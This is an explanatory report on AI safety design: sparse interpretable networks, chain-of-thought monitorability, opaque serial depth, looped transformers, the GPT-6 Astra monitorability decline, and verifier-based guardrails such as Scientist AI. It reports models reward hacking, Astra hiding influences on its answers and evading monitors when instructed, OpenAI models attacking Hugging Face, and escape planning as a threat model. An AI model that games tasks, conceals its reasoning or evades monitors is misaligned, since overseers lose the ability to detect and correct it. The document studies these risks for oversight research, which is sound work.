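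Limiting how many neurons are active may be more efficient than limiting weights. The model that Korznikov and colleagues built has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward block and keeps only the eight most active for each token. A second AI model described what activated each neuron, then used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce the sparse model's prediction almost fully, and the median was 12.

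From 35 training runs, the researchers estimated that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a feed-forward block about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Replacing a dense network required a larger increase, with the sparse model eight times as wide as the dense model with the same loss. All these models had five layers and were trained on simple children's stories, so the ratios may not apply to large models.

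### Reading ordinary models after training

Most interpretability research studies dense models after they are trained, so it doesn't affect their capability. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns to rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few recognisable features. A transcoder learns to imitate a whole feed-forward block using such features. In an ordinary model, nobody knows the true features, so it is hard to tell whether these tools have found them.

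Korznikov and colleagues could check the vectors each tool found because they knew which neurons their model used. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder's vectors scored 0.71 on average and the autoencoder's scored 0.47. So both tools gave an imperfect picture even of a simple model designed to be readable.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two approaches with bridges, learned maps that translate activations between a sparse model and a dense one, each with only four layers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

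Another way to avoid training a sparse model from scratch is to rewrite the matrices of a finished one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each intermediate unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can test it separately. The method needed less than 1% as much data as a transcoder of similar accuracy, and usually gave circuits with fewer connections. Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, and all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the much smaller GPT-2 Small. Replacing all the matrices required fine-tuning because their small errors add up.

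A readable version may also work differently from the original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention in trained models sparse and found that the new circuits only partly matched the old ones. If a developer deploys a dense model and uses a sparse version to explain it, a safety check could pass on a computation that the deployed model never performs. Deploying the sparse model itself avoids this problem.

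Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges only for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which would take far less compute than explaining a whole frontier model. They also acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, even a perfectly sparse network would be too complicated for people to read.

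## Limiting reasoning that leaves no readable trace

Overseers have less need to read a network's weights if the model writes its reasoning down. Current reasoning models do this in their chains of thought, partly because a standard transformer has no other way to carry out a long calculation. Newer designs can remove that restriction, but many safety researchers want developers to keep it.

### Why a transformer has to write

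A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and attention lets a token use results from earlier tokens only at the same layer. In layer 30, for example, attention uses the vectors that earlier tokens had on entering layer 30. Hidden results can therefore move up through the layers or forward to later tokens, but not back to earlier layers. Only the tokens the model writes return to the first layer, where the whole network can process them again.

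Suppose a problem has 200 steps that must happen in order, with no shortcuts, and each step takes at least one layer. A single pass through the K2 flagship's 61 layers could complete at most 61 of them, so the model would have to write down at least three intermediate results. The model can do much work in parallel within a pass, such as comparing many possible answers, but this doesn't help with steps that depend on one another.

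*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of harmful intent, so that the developer can block or review the action. Roughly 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations wrote the paper. When a model cheats on a task, its chain of thought often reveals this in phrases such as "Let's hack", so a monitor that reads the reasoning catches more cases than one that sees only the actions.

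A model may write out its reasoning because the task requires it or only because it tends to. Training could remove the tendency, for example if a developer rewards shorter reasoning. The requirement is a firmer basis for oversight because it comes from the architecture, but it applies only to tasks that need more sequential reasoning than fits in one forward pass. Even then, it guarantees only that some of the reasoning passes through the text, and a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default because models learn to write from human text.

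They also warn that monitorability is fragile. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers may let the written reasoning drift away from readable language. Training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning may make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision. New architectures could make written reasoning unnecessary.

The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and deploy, but it does not call for a ban on architectures without monitorable reasoning. A developer that deploys one should document that decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise recommends using monitorability as a key measure in such decisions in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

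### Measuring hidden computation

Researchers can test a finished model's monitorability directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring the legibility and coverage of a model's chain of thought, which roughly means whether the text is coherent and contains the reasoning one would expect. But a developer choosing an architecture needs to estimate monitorability before training the model.

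*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) shows how developers can calculate a model's opaque serial depth, the length of its longest unreadable stretch of computation, from its design alone. The measure is not a simple layer count, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, and an attention layer does more sequential work than a normalisation layer.

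They instead break the network down into elementary steps, each of which combines at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because adding them in pairs leaves four numbers, then two, then one. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps. Operations that can happen at the same time count only once. The depth of a function $f$ is then

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{length}(P),$$

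where $C$ is any circuit of elementary steps that computes $f$, and $P$ is any path through that circuit. Taking the minimum over circuits means that a network doesn't count as deep merely because its program does things in sequence that it could do at once. A limit on the size of the circuit rules out a giant table listing the answer to every possible input. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any computation between readable points.

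For example, take a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a nonlinear function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, which takes 4 steps. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3 steps, for a total of 9.

Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, shallow circuits of reasonable size cannot solve certain problems, including a general form of planning. A network with little depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single pass. The theory applies to what happens as problems grow, so it cannot be used to set a safe depth for any particular model.

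Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is usually impractical, so the researchers calculated upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, treating every token as readable, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The formula for the larger model is

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the second term is only 340, and doubling the text would add just 20 steps.

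Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates bounds on opaque depth automatically, though its results are about 28% higher than their hand-calculated ones. It gave 4,096 for a mixture of experts with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They conclude that mixtures of experts probably have less opaque depth than dense models. But the mixture of experts they tested had only 28 layers, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from using experts.

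The choice of architecture can matter far more. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the width, $T$ is the number of tokens and $K$ is the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | How hidden results travel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | Up through the layers of one pass |
| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ | Also from each token to the next, in a hidden state |
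| Continuous latent reasoning | $LK(\log T + \log D)$ | From the last layer back to the first, as a vector |
| Opaque memory | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | Through stored activations that later passes read and update |

In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. Researchers at Meta proposed one such design, COCONUT, in 2024. A model that takes 1,000 hidden steps before answering can perform 1,000 full passes in a row without producing any text for a monitor to read. Opaque memory can extend this unreadable chain across separate conversations, while memory stored as readable text does not add to it.

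These results depend heavily on what counts as readable. If researchers could reliably translate the vectors in latent reasoning into words, each translated step would end one opaque stretch and begin another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from an intermediate step alone, but acknowledge that deciding whether a step is readable still requires judgement.

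### Redwood's version of the measure

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research replaced much of that judgement with a rule. They treat an output as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. The rule also requires that the developer has not since added outputs without such a meaning, or trained the model to encode something else in the old ones. Invented tokens and blends of several words therefore count as opaque.

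A chain of thought that becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as readable. The team chose this rule so that a developer can calculate the depth before training, but it means that a low depth does not show that anyone can follow the finished model's reasoning.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and text length $S$, their depth is approximately

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big),$$

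where the brackets mean rounding up. Most of the steps come from long sums. Each layer has three sums over the width: one to produce the queries, keys and values, one to combine the heads and one to enter the feed-forward block. A fourth sum, over the feed-forward block's wider middle vector, takes $\log_2 d + 2$ steps if that vector is four times as wide. Attention adds a sum over the text and one over the 128 numbers in a typical query, which takes 7 steps. About 8 further steps cover everything else, and $2 + 7 + 8$ gives the 17.

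A model might have 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072. The base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17, so each layer takes $4 \times 13 + 17 + 17 = 86$ steps.

| Design | Calculation | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pass | $60 \times 86$ | 5,160 |
| All layers looped twice | $2 \times 5{,}160$ | 10,320 |
| 1,000 latent reasoning steps | $1{,}000 \times 5{,}160$ | 5,160,000 |

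Doubling the width of the ordinary model would add only 240 steps, and doubling the text length only 60.

The numbers in the two papers cannot be compared directly because the papers define a step differently. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Google DeepMind's bound is 4,490 and Redwood's is 1,954. Redwood counts any operation on two 32-bit values as a single step, so several simple operations can merge into one, and one value can hold two 16-bit numbers. Comparing one company's figure under the first definition with another's under the second could make a difference in definitions look like a difference between their models.

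Redwood's measure also gives a misleading result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model that uses doubly stochastic mixing. Each run of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm adds about 100 steps, and the model does two runs in each of its 61 layers, for a total of about 12,200 steps. But each run only rescales 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't do any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Residual designs without a mixing matrix would avoid these steps.

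Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 is a less clear case. Like Qwen's hybrid models, it uses recurrent layers that carry a hidden state from token to token. The software normally updates that state one token at a time, but a mathematically equivalent method can run much of the calculation in parallel. The depth of the computation therefore rises moderately instead of in proportion to the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues find this increase somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacking ordinary layers.

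Ordinary scaling adds depth slowly. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers split it between model size and data in the usual way, depth will grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. By Redwood's count, no open model that writes its reasoning has a depth above 17,000.

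### Recurrent depth and what it saves

A model with recurrent depth, or looped transformer, passes each token through the same layers several times before producing the next token. The idea dates back to *Universal Transformers* (2018). Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from 2026. Each token goes through the model's 22 layers and then through the same 22 again, for 44 layer passes.

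The model stores weights for only 22 layers, about half as many as an ordinary 44-layer model. It needs about as much arithmetic, though, because it runs those layers twice. The memory for attention doesn't shrink either, since the keys and values differ between passes. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing them, which halved that memory but made the model worse. A third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

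Looping can still save compute by making a smaller or narrower network more capable. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka describes, ran the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model twice. It narrowed the network to offset the extra work and added experts to restore the number of parameters. Based on models with up to 54 billion non-embedding parameters, the study estimated that the looped design needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss.

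*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) mentions studies that found savings of 50% to 90%, but the size of the savings depends on what the researchers compare. *SMELT* is a better guide to the overall benefit because it kept compute per token, total parameters and attention memory roughly equal.

Extra loops seem to help with reasoning more than with knowledge. In one set of experiments that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. A 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025, with two opening layers, four shared layers and two closing layers, showed a similar pattern. Its developers varied the number of loops during training. Its performance on a common-sense test mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while its performance on mathematics and programming kept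 improving.

Whoever runs that model can choose the number of loops. With 8 loops, a token goes through 36 layer passes, and with 64 it goes through 260. A developer could therefore release a looped model with a low limit and raise its opaque depth later without changing the weights, if the model still works well with more loops.

A looped model can still write a chain of thought. Looping adds computation before each token, and a few loops have a similar effect to adding ordinary layers. A 60-layer network that runs twice has about the same opaque depth as a 120-layer network that runs once.

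This changes if the loops share their keys and values, as the developers of the 3.5-billion-parameter model also proposed. An early loop for one token can then use the result of a late loop for the previous token. Hidden results return to an earlier stage of processing without appearing in the text, so limiting the number of loops per token would not stop the depth from growing with every token.

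### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI has not confirmed this. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.

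Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told followers that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The 2025 position paper had asked developers only to consider and document the effect of a new architecture, so it set no such line. According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

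Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the position paper, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This would rule out thousands of latent steps per token. The change from Astra's immediate predecessors is harder to judge, because OpenAI has not published their depths. Pachocki also did not specify whether the figure refers to one token or a whole answer, which matters if loops share their keys and values.

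Two days after the report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given Astra a range of tasks and asked a second model questions about what it had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The second model saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or both.

The monitor did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning when given only the chain of thought. It generally also did worse when given everything, but better when given only the actions and outputs. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which were more often nearly empty or missing the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when both models wrote longer chains, but it remained in some tests. For example, some of Astra's answers to health questions changed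 after OpenAI added a patient's opinion to the prompt, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

OpenAI also measured controllability of the chain of thought, meaning how well a model can follow instructions to change its written reasoning. High controllability is undesirable because a model could use it to hide something. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for chains of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

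The UK AI Security Institute reached similar conclusions in its own review. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the institute found that Astra could solve much harder problems without visible reasoning and that its raw reasoning was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. The institute's results suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

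Despite these findings, OpenAI released the model, arguing that it was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could be because Astra's chain of thought reveals less.

### Did the architecture cause the decline?

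OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability. It found that controllability increased during reinforcement learning and was correlated with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. In the system card, this denial covers only controllability, though The Stack applied it to the whole fall in monitorability. Pachocki did say more broadly that monitorability was declining for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes, and promised to explain them later.

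Sheffield and colleagues disagree. They think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly to the decline. OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so even if Pachocki's statement is correct, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Greater depth would also help explain why Astra can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning.

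Raschka thinks that Astra probably uses loops but doubts that they obscure its reasoning much. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance, and few people would call Sol unreadable for that reason. Greater capability explains shorter chains of reasoning, but not why Astra's reasoning sometimes left out an influence on its answer even at matched lengths.

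The public evidence can't settle the question. The best test would compare two versions of the model with the same training but different depths, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison. The company knows much more about Astra than its critics do, but it has a stake in the answer. Its denial deserves more weight for controllability, which it traced through training, than for the overall fall in monitorability.

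### The case for restraint and its critics

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged from the start that written reasoning is an incomplete record. A model may have a harmful plan even when its chain of thought looks harmless, and some dangerous actions may require little reasoning. Limiting opaque depth helps mainly against harmful projects that need a long series of dependent steps, such as planning an escape from a developer's control and adapting the plan when something goes wrong.

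An incomplete record can still be valuable. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, said that monitoring the chain of thought currently has no good substitute.

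Some researchers hope to read the hidden computation instead. Google DeepMind researchers found they could often understand the hidden vectors in DiffusionGemma, a language model that revises many tokens in parallel. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations. Sheffield and colleagues expect these methods to work less well as models grow. They also expect models with great opaque depth to develop ways of thinking further from human concepts, which would make the vectors harder to translate.

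A more serious objection is that monitorability may decline even if developers keep the standard architecture. If larger and better-trained models can do more in a single pass, keeping that architecture only delays the decline. Astra is some evidence for this whichever explanation is right, because OpenAI links the rise in controllability to reinforcement learning. Architectural restraint is therefore not enough to keep models monitorable.

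At the growth rate Sheffield and colleagues project, looping a whole network twice immediately adds as much depth as about three and a half years of ordinary scaling. A thousand latent steps would add the equivalent of 34 years of scaling. Delaying that added depth by years could give researchers time to develop other ways of overseeing models. But depth is only a proxy for hidden reasoning ability, and nobody knows how much a looped layer adds compared with a new one.

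Avoiding loops for safety also makes training less efficient. If the *SMELT* estimate holds for frontier models, a developer that avoids loops would need about 7% to 22% more training compute to reach the same loss. That would be a substantial expense for a large run and would give an advantage to competitors that use loops.

As far as is known, developers give up less by avoiding latent reasoning, because its benefits are less established. The *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), for example, passes its final vector from each token to the next alongside the text. Raschka reports that a one-billion-parameter version wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but its solutions were no longer shorter after the developers trained it to follow instructions. Later designs could bring larger gains, which would make it harder for developers to keep avoiding latent reasoning.

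Korbak and colleagues also object to strict commitments because training that directly corrects a model's reasoning might make the model safer, even if it makes the chain of thought a somewhat less reliable record. A rule that always protected the chain of thought could rule out such training. This is a reason for flexibility about training, but it doesn't justify adding an unreadable channel to the network.

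The evidence favours limiting opaque depth over banning loops. A ban would forbid a 30-layer network that runs twice, for a total depth of 60 layers, but allow a 120-layer network that runs once. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications, and OpenAI's Micah Carroll has called for shared bounds on monitorability. Redwood has proposed that companies report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

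Such a limit would have to cover whole systems as well as single models. Redwood's measure counts an exchange of hidden vectors between agents as part of the same opaque chain, but it measures only the chain's length. Thousands of agents working in parallel could do far more hidden computation than one agent with a chain of the same length. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

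## Checking a model's outputs against a separate world model

Overseers depend less on readable reasoning if a separate part of the system decides whether an output is safe. Several researchers therefore propose systems in which one part suggests actions and other parts predict the consequences and block any action that is too risky. The part that suggests actions can stay as unreadable as any current model.

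*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named one family of these designs. A guaranteed safe AI system contains a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that must certify either each action or the whole AI system. The resulting guarantee concerns the output's effects on the outside world, unlike a Lipschitz bound. The paper ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide.

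| Part | Job | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of an action | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved consistent with physical laws |
| Safety specification | Defines acceptable effects | A written rule that an opaque AI interprets | A formal statement of everything people want |
| Verifier | Certifies that the effects are acceptable | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to check |

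Adding these parts leaves the original network unchanged, so they are an external safeguard for the network and a design measure only for the system as a whole.

### One action through the three parts

Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a water tank that is 100 cm deep and filled to 80 cm. It proposes letting in enough water to raise the level by 22 cm. Meanwhile, an outlet drains about 10 cm, though the amount varies.

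The world model predicts the new level as

$$80 + 22 - 10 + w = 92 + w,$$

where $w$ is a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm. The safety specification allows an action only if the probability of an overflow is at most 1 in 10,000. The verifier then calculates that the tank overflows only if $w$ exceeds 8 cm, or four standard deviations. If the error follows a normal distribution, the probability is about 1 in 32,000, so the verifier approves the action. If the AI had asked for 23 cm, the probability would have been about 1 in 4,300, and the verifier would have refused.

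Under Knightian uncertainty, engineers know the range of a quantity but have no basis for assigning probabilities within it. If the standard deviation could be anywhere from 2 to 2.5 cm, a cautious verifier must use 2.5. The risk of the original action then rises to about 1 in 1,500, and the verifier rejects it. Allowing for this uncertainty makes the guarantee more trustworthy but blocks a larger number of useful actions.

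Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. At one action every ten minutes, 1,000 actions take about a week, and the chance that the tank overflows at least once in that time could be as high as 10%. The specification therefore needs to cover the whole period of operation.

### Proofs about a model and guarantees about the world

The verifier's calculation is correct for the world model, but the world model may be wrong. The proof covers only a tank with a working outlet. If the outlet is blocked, the level rises to 102 cm and the tank overflows.

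Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. Suppose a proof rules out every violation in the model over $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, the proof guarantees only a 37% chance of success. The real chance may be much higher, since many errors in a model are harmless.

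They also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong. If the water ends up 10 cm above the forecast, for example, a backup controller could close the inlet. Other systems need a more elaborate backup, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

### A predictor without goals

Engineers can write equations for a tank but not for most of what a general-purpose AI might affect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes learning the world model instead. Its Scientist AI would generate competing theories to explain its data and weight them by how simple they are and how well they fit. A second component would use the theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system would answer questions without pursuing any goal in the world.

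Ordinary language models learn to imitate human text, including text by people who deceive others or protect themselves. Scientist AI's training data would record most text as an event, such as "this author wrote X", and treat the truth of X as a separate unknown. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, a property that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call consequence invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They expect the data format to help against prompt injection as well, because the model would treat a hidden command only as something that someone wrote.

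### The rule for blocking an action

As a check on another AI, the 2025 version works in three steps:

1. It lists plausible interpretations of a safety rule. "Do not flood the room" might forbid any spill, or only one that causes damage.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. If that probability exceeds a threshold, it rejects the action.

The theories may disagree about the risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, suggest multiplying each theory's plausibility by the harm it predicts, picking the theory with the largest product, and using that theory's estimate. In the tank example, the figures might be:

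| Theory | Plausibility | Risk of overflow | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outlet works | 90% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| The outlet is partly blocked | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| The outlet is fully blocked | 1% | 100% | 1% |

The average risk is about 1.2%, so a system that used the average would allow the action under a 2% limit. Under the cautious rule, the system uses the last theory, which puts the risk at 100%, and blocks the action. The rule becomes less strict as readings make a blockage less plausible. With enough independent observations, the risk under the true theory will not exceed the cautious estimate, provided that the true theory is among the candidates and started with a probability above zero.

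The 2026 version compares acting with not acting. If $p_1$ is the predicted probability of harm when the system releases an answer and $p_0$ is the probability when it withholds the answer, the system withholds it if

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha.$$

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction". If the risk of harm without an answer were 0.1%, the left side of the formula would be about 6.1, far above a threshold of, say, 1.

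Because the formula compares odds, it catches small but serious increases, such as a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. It is less sensitive when harm is already likely. With a threshold of 1, it would allow an answer that raised the risk from 50% to 70%. Developers would need a lower threshold, or an additional limit on the absolute increase, to prevent this.

### What developers have built

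Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero launched with $40 million and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

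The theory is much more developed than the engineering. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper sets requirements for converting text into the new data format but doesn't supply a finished algorithm, and it leaves most empirical testing to future work. LawZero has published experiments on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but these tested whether the models could detect disturbances to their own activations. They did not measure how many harmful actions a guardrail would stop or how many harmless ones it would block. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale.

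The Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started from the guaranteed safe approach. In 2024 it set out to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings behind a verifying "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind one. The programme later moved £18 million from machine-learning work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) said it did this because it now expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

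Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the programme also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and had turned to making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. This work could make the systems around a model safer, but its goal is much narrower than certifying everything a frontier model does.

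### What the checks would cost

Neither group has measured the resources its full design would require. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and he hopes to secure the resources to train one at frontier scale. If training a guardrail took as much compute as training the agent, total training compute would double, though one guardrail could serve many agents.

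Running the predictor would take additional compute. The 2026 rule needs two estimates of harm per decision, one for acting and one for not acting. The predictor can make each estimate more accurate by averaging over many sampled explanations. With 20 samples per estimate, each decision would take 40 evaluations, and each evaluation might involve several statements.

LawZero says its design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that claim covers only the honesty of the predictions, not the extra compute or the useful actions a cautious guardrail would block. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the cost per system would fall over time because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods, whereas they would have to repeat thorough tests for every new model.

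### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the world may be too complex to model accurately. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate prediction is possible. This last reply is weaker, because the AI's knowledge may be spread through weights that nobody can read, while the verifier needs a model that people can trust. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a research agenda for narrowing this gap with agents that would build a formally checkable model as they learn.

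Even with a perfect world model, the specification may leave out something people care about. The tank's specification forbids overflows but would allow the AI to let the tank run dry. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that narrow specifications can still be valuable, such as one for a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. AI could help find gaps by generating cases where two proposed specifications conflict. For general-purpose systems, the problem remains open. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They hope an imperfect definition will be good enough for a guardrail, since the predictor isn't trained to pursue or avoid the outcome the definition describes.

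The third objection is that verification may not scale. In 2024, proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised work. AI-written proofs weaken this objection considerably, because a small, trusted program can check a proof no matter how unreliable the model that wrote it. A similar approach may work for neural controllers, where an AI searches for a certificate and a separate program checks it. The certificate could be an energy-like quantity that falls at every step, which shows that a power grid will settle down. Finding the certificate may be very hard, but checking it takes much less computation.

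But proofs have to keep up with a growing volume of AI-written code. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't correct a wrong world model or an incomplete specification. Ammann notes that when AI takes over the proving, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

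The remaining objection is that a predictor could become an agent. It might develop hidden goals during training, for instance. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

$$C \times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

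Nobody can calculate either number directly. To show why $R$ might be tiny, the paper gives the example of a harmful plan that requires 10,000 separate errors of judgement. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share that made all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. This example depends on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume. If a single bias caused all 10,000 errors and 1% of predictors had it, the share would be 1%.

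A predictor can influence events even without goals. A forecast that a bank will fail may come true because it leads customers to withdraw their money. A reassuring forecast might also have come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, or having openly written code choose between the possible answers using audited criteria.

People could also deliberately turn the predictor into an agent. They would only need to ask it which action best achieves a goal, carry out that action, and include the result in the next question. Bengio and colleagues would normally keep the predictor from remembering earlier questions, and would put any agent built around it behind a guardrail. Someone with a copy of the weights could remove both protections, and the 2026 safety proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

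## Whether developers under-invest in design relative to governance

A guardrail that doubles training compute, or a readable network that needs a hundred times as much, will exist only if someone pays for it. Some critics argue that AI developers put their safety effort in the wrong place. Developers write policies, test finished models and hire auditors, when in the critics' view they should change how the models work. The argument has three premises:

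1. Some design measures reduce the risk from large models.
2. Developers put too little into those measures.
3. Some of the effort that goes into governance and compliance would reduce risk more if it went into design.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Even if developers spend too little on design, for example, they might do better to take the extra money from work on more capable models than from audits.

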